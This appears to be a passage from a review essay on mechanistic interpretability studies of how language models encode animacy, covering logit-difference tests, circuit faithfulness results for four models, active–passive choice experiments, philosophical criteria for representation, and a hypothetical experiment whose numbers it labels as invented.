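A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Punzo and colleagues averaged the logits of 401 to 450 nouns for people (the set A) and of a similar number of nouns for inanimate things (the set I). For an unfinished sentence x, the average logit difference is:

m(x) = (1/|A|) Σ logit(a | x) − (1/|I|) Σ logit(i | x)

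In this formula, a is a noun from A and i is a noun from I. Suppose that after "examined", nouns for people average 4 and nouns for things average 3, while after "blinded", nouns for people average 3 and nouns for things average 4. The score is then 1 for the first sentence and −1 for the second.

A model solved a pair only if the first score was positive and the second negative. Random guessing would solve 25 per cent of pairs, and the four models solved between 45 and 50 per cent. This test may understate how much the models respond to the verb. A model with scores of 3 and 1 fails because both are positive, even though the verb has shifted its preference by two points, as in the example above.

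#### Finding the circuit

The researchers then ranked the connections between components by how much each one contributed to the difference between the two sentences. Testing hundreds of thousands of connections one at a time would be slow, so they estimated each connection's effect by multiplying the change in its signal by the average slope of the score over several steps between the two signals. If the signal changes by 2 and the slopes are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the estimated effect is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Using only the first slope would give 0.2, which could make an important connection look minor.

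To test a circuit, they ran the model on the second sentence while supplying the chosen connections with their signals from the first. Faithfulness is the share of the original difference that this restores:

faithfulness = (m(patched) − m(second)) / (m(first) − m(second))

If patching moves the score in the example from −1 to 0.7, faithfulness is 1.7/2, or 0.85. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that reached this level:

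| Model | Connections in the circuit | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Faithfulness without the top 20 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1,342 | 0.862 | 94.0% | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.921 | 98.1% | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.879 | 97.3% | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.856 | 97.6% | 0.015 |

Qwen's circuit contains only 1.74 per cent of the model's connections, compared with 7 to 13 per cent for the other models, but it has about nine times as many connections as GPT-2's circuit. Random circuits of the same size were 86 to 94 percentage points less faithful than the circuits the researchers found.

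The last column comes from the reverse test. The researchers kept the whole model but replaced the signals on the 20 highest-ranked connections with those from the other sentence, and the preference almost disappeared. No other set of 20 that they tried reduced faithfulness below 0.58.

It is less clear that those 20 connections are specific to animacy. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The two sentences differ only in the verb, so replacing the signal on this connection comes close to replacing the verb, which could disrupt any prediction that depends on it. Researchers could check this by removing the same connections and testing whether the model still expects "water" after "flooded by the" and "fire" after "burned by the", a choice that doesn't depend on animacy because both are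 inanimate.

Information about the verb was available from the start, and MLPs in later layers had the most direct effect on the choice of noun. Attention heads mostly moved information between positions, and they attended to nearly the same positions in both sentences. In Llama, the pattern suggests that information passes from the verb to "by" and then to the final "the", with each word attending to the one before it in this chain. Information could pass in a similar way from "dog" to "You" to "very", but nobody appears to have tested this.

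#### New sentences and new completions

Punzo and colleagues next tested the circuits on passives from BLiMP, a standard set of grammar tests, such as "Amanda was respected by some". They also replaced the common nouns with names, using people's names as the animate completions and names of places, organisations, products and works as the inanimate ones:

| Model | Circuit, new sentences | Circuit, new completions | Circuit, both new | Full model, both new |
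|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95% | 69% | 5% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% | 84% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% | 94% |

The circuit often still worked after either change alone, but usually failed after both. Punzo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's circuit may transfer poorly because it is smaller, but it is smaller only as a share of the model. It has more connections than GPT-2's or Gemma's circuit.

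The 5 per cent for GPT-2 is too low to be the result of random choice. The BLiMP sentences all call for an animate completion, so the circuit must have favoured inanimate names almost every time. It may have had a general bias towards them, which would hide any remaining sensitivity to the verb. Paired sentences calling for inanimate completions would show whether the verb still shifted the preference in the right direction.

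When the researchers searched again using names as completions, 63 to 94 per cent of the connections in each new circuit also belonged to the old one, so the models seem to reuse part of the old circuit for names.

The study doesn't cover animals, talking objects, AI systems or pronouns. Its method would work for "you" if the paired prompts differed only in the addressee and the two word sets contained adjectives that fit after "You are very". The circuits themselves may not transfer, since they performed badly when both the sentence and the completion changed.

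### Attention heads and the choice between active and passive

Animacy also affects how people build sentences. Li, Cong and Francis (2025), in *Beyond Binary Animacy*, studied clauses that pick out one person or thing from several. To identify a man, English speakers usually choose the passive "the man who's being punched by the woman". To identify a sandbag, they are much more willing to use the active "the sandbag that the woman is punching". Five speakers described 20 pictures each:

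| Who or what the speaker identifies | Who or what is acting | Passive clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Animate | Animate | 96% |
| Inanimate | Animate | 63% |
| Animate | Inanimate | 95% |
| Inanimate | Inanimate | 82% |

The researchers then gave language models 384 short stories, each with an active and a passive answer, and recorded which answer had the lower surprisal. DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2, came closest to the human pattern, with a correlation of 0.98, while GPT-Neo's correlation was −0.66. Each correlation compares only four pairs of percentages, one for each row of the table, so even 0.98 is modest evidence. DistilGPT-2's surprisal results accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the human results, but when the researchers asked it to pick the more natural answer, its choices accounted for only about 12 per cent.

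Li and colleagues argue that the models' training text can't fully explain this sensitivity to animacy. They looked for such clauses in more than 8,000 sentences from a web collection similar to GPT-2's training data and found that the proportions did not match human choices. But the published percentages imply that they found about 107 clauses. Only five had two animate nouns, and only two had an inanimate thing acting on an animate one, which is too few to show what a model would learn from the full collection.

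Punzo and colleagues report that *Mechanistic interpretability of Animacy effects on structure choice in GPT-2* (Li, Cong and Francis, 2026) identified attention heads in GPT-2 Small that mediate the effect of animacy on the choice between active and passive. Such a head must carry information that influences the choice, so changing its output should weaken that effect.

Both studies examined GPT-2 Small, so researchers could check whether the same attention heads appear in both. Even if the studies shared no heads, their findings would not contradict each other, because choosing a sentence structure may require different information from choosing a noun.

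A head's attention pattern alone doesn't reliably show what the head contributes. Several of the later heads in the core of GPT-2's circuit attend mainly to the start of the text, which is identical in the two sentences of a pair and so can't supply the information that distinguishes "examined" from "blinded". That information must come from the smaller share of attention the head gives to other words, or from small changes in how it divides its attention.

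For "you", a researcher could reasonably start with the attention heads that produce the active–passive effect. They could swap each head's output at "You" between the dog and stone stories, then repeat the swap in the versions addressed to Tom. If swapping a head's output affects the continuation equally in both sets of stories, the head probably carries information about the nearby noun regardless of who is being addressed.

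### When an activation counts as a representation

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a LessWrong post, uses a distinction from philosophy between vehicles and contents. The vehicle is the thing that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is what it represents, such as "the addressee is alive". Changing the animacy score at "You" and seeing the predicted change in output can establish that the vehicle affects the output, but it can still leave the content uncertain, because "the addressee is alive" and "the addressee can get hungry" may predict the same next word.

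Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria and ways to test them with probes. Applied to "You", they are:

1. **Information:** the activation carries information about the addressee's animacy.
2. **Use:** the model uses that information to perform a particular task, such as continuing the sentence.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the activation can get the addressee's animacy wrong.

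The third criterion, that a representation can misrepresent, separates representations from mere signs. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, whereas a fire alarm can falsely signal a fire when somebody burns toast.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes a family of theories with similar requirements. Internal states must have a relation to the world that a system can use, such as a correlation, and they must interact in processes that help the system perform a task. A probe tests for the correlation, but an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it.

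*Representation in large language models* (2025) raises two objections to Harding's account, one of which is that it ties representation to a task. Suppose the activation at "You" helps the model choose "hungry" and later helps it choose between "it" and "he". Under Harding's criteria, researchers would have to establish a representation separately for each task, while a more general account could explain both choices with a single representation. The paper accepts that this is no serious fault for Harding's purpose, which is to test particular language systems. The BLiMP results also support her caution, since a general claim based on the original passives would have been wrong about how the circuits behaved on new passives.

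The other objection concerns misrepresentation. Harding and Shea want accurate representations to explain success and inaccurate ones to explain failure. *Representation in large language models* replies that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success. For example, a model that represents every talking addressee as human would be wrong about parrots, talking stones and chatbots, but it could still continue most conversations sensibly. Harding could answer that accuracy matters only as far as the task requires, but that answer relies on the link to a task, which the paper has already rejected.

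In an experiment on "you", looking for errors is worthwhile even if a definition of representation doesn't require them. Errors help identify what the model represents, because a representation of "alive" would produce errors in different stories than a representation of "able to talk".

### One imagined result about "you"

Suppose a researcher obtains these results for 40 kinds of object, each in a talking and a plain version of the story. All the numbers are invented, and a positive continuation score favours words suited to living things:

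| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe distinguishes talking from plain objects when Anna addresses them | 84% |
| Probe distinguishes them when Anna addresses Tom | 56% |
| Continuation score, plain object | −2.0 |
| Continuation score, talking object | 1.0 |
| Plain object with the talking object's animacy score | −0.8 |
| Largest shift towards 1.0 from 100 control directions | 0.1 |
| Model still names the right addressee after the swap | 98% |

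The probe results meet the information criterion, since guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time and the probe does much worse when Anna addresses Tom. They don't yet show that the information is about animacy rather than joke-telling, so the researcher still needs the stories about sleeping or frightened objects.

The swap also provides evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. It restores 40 per cent of the difference between plain and talking objects, calculated in the same way as faithfulness: (−0.8 + 2.0) / (1.0 + 2.0). Swapping along the control directions has almost no effect, and the model still identifies who Anna is talking to. The other 60 per cent may come from information that passes directly from words such as "jokes" to "very", or that is carried at "You" along directions the axis misses.

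Testing for misrepresentation requires a different kind of story. Suppose Anna speaks to a lion carved from stone. The probe's score at "You" is as high as for a real lion, and the model continues with "hungry". If the researcher lowers the score to that of a plain stone and "smooth" becomes more likely than "hungry", the high score helps to explain the mistake.

The direction may instead represent being shaped like an animal, in which case the score for the stone lion was correct. A talking puddle would help decide between the two readings, because it is alive in the story but isn't shaped like an animal. If the puddle also scores high, shape alone can't explain the scores, and "alive" better describes what the direction represents.

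Under Harding's criteria, that result would support the claim that the activation represents the addressee's animacy for the task of continuing Anna's sentence. A more general claim would need a second task, such as predicting whether the narrator later calls the stone "it" or "he". If the swap affects the adjectives but not the pronoun, the researcher should claim only that the model uses this information to choose adjectives.
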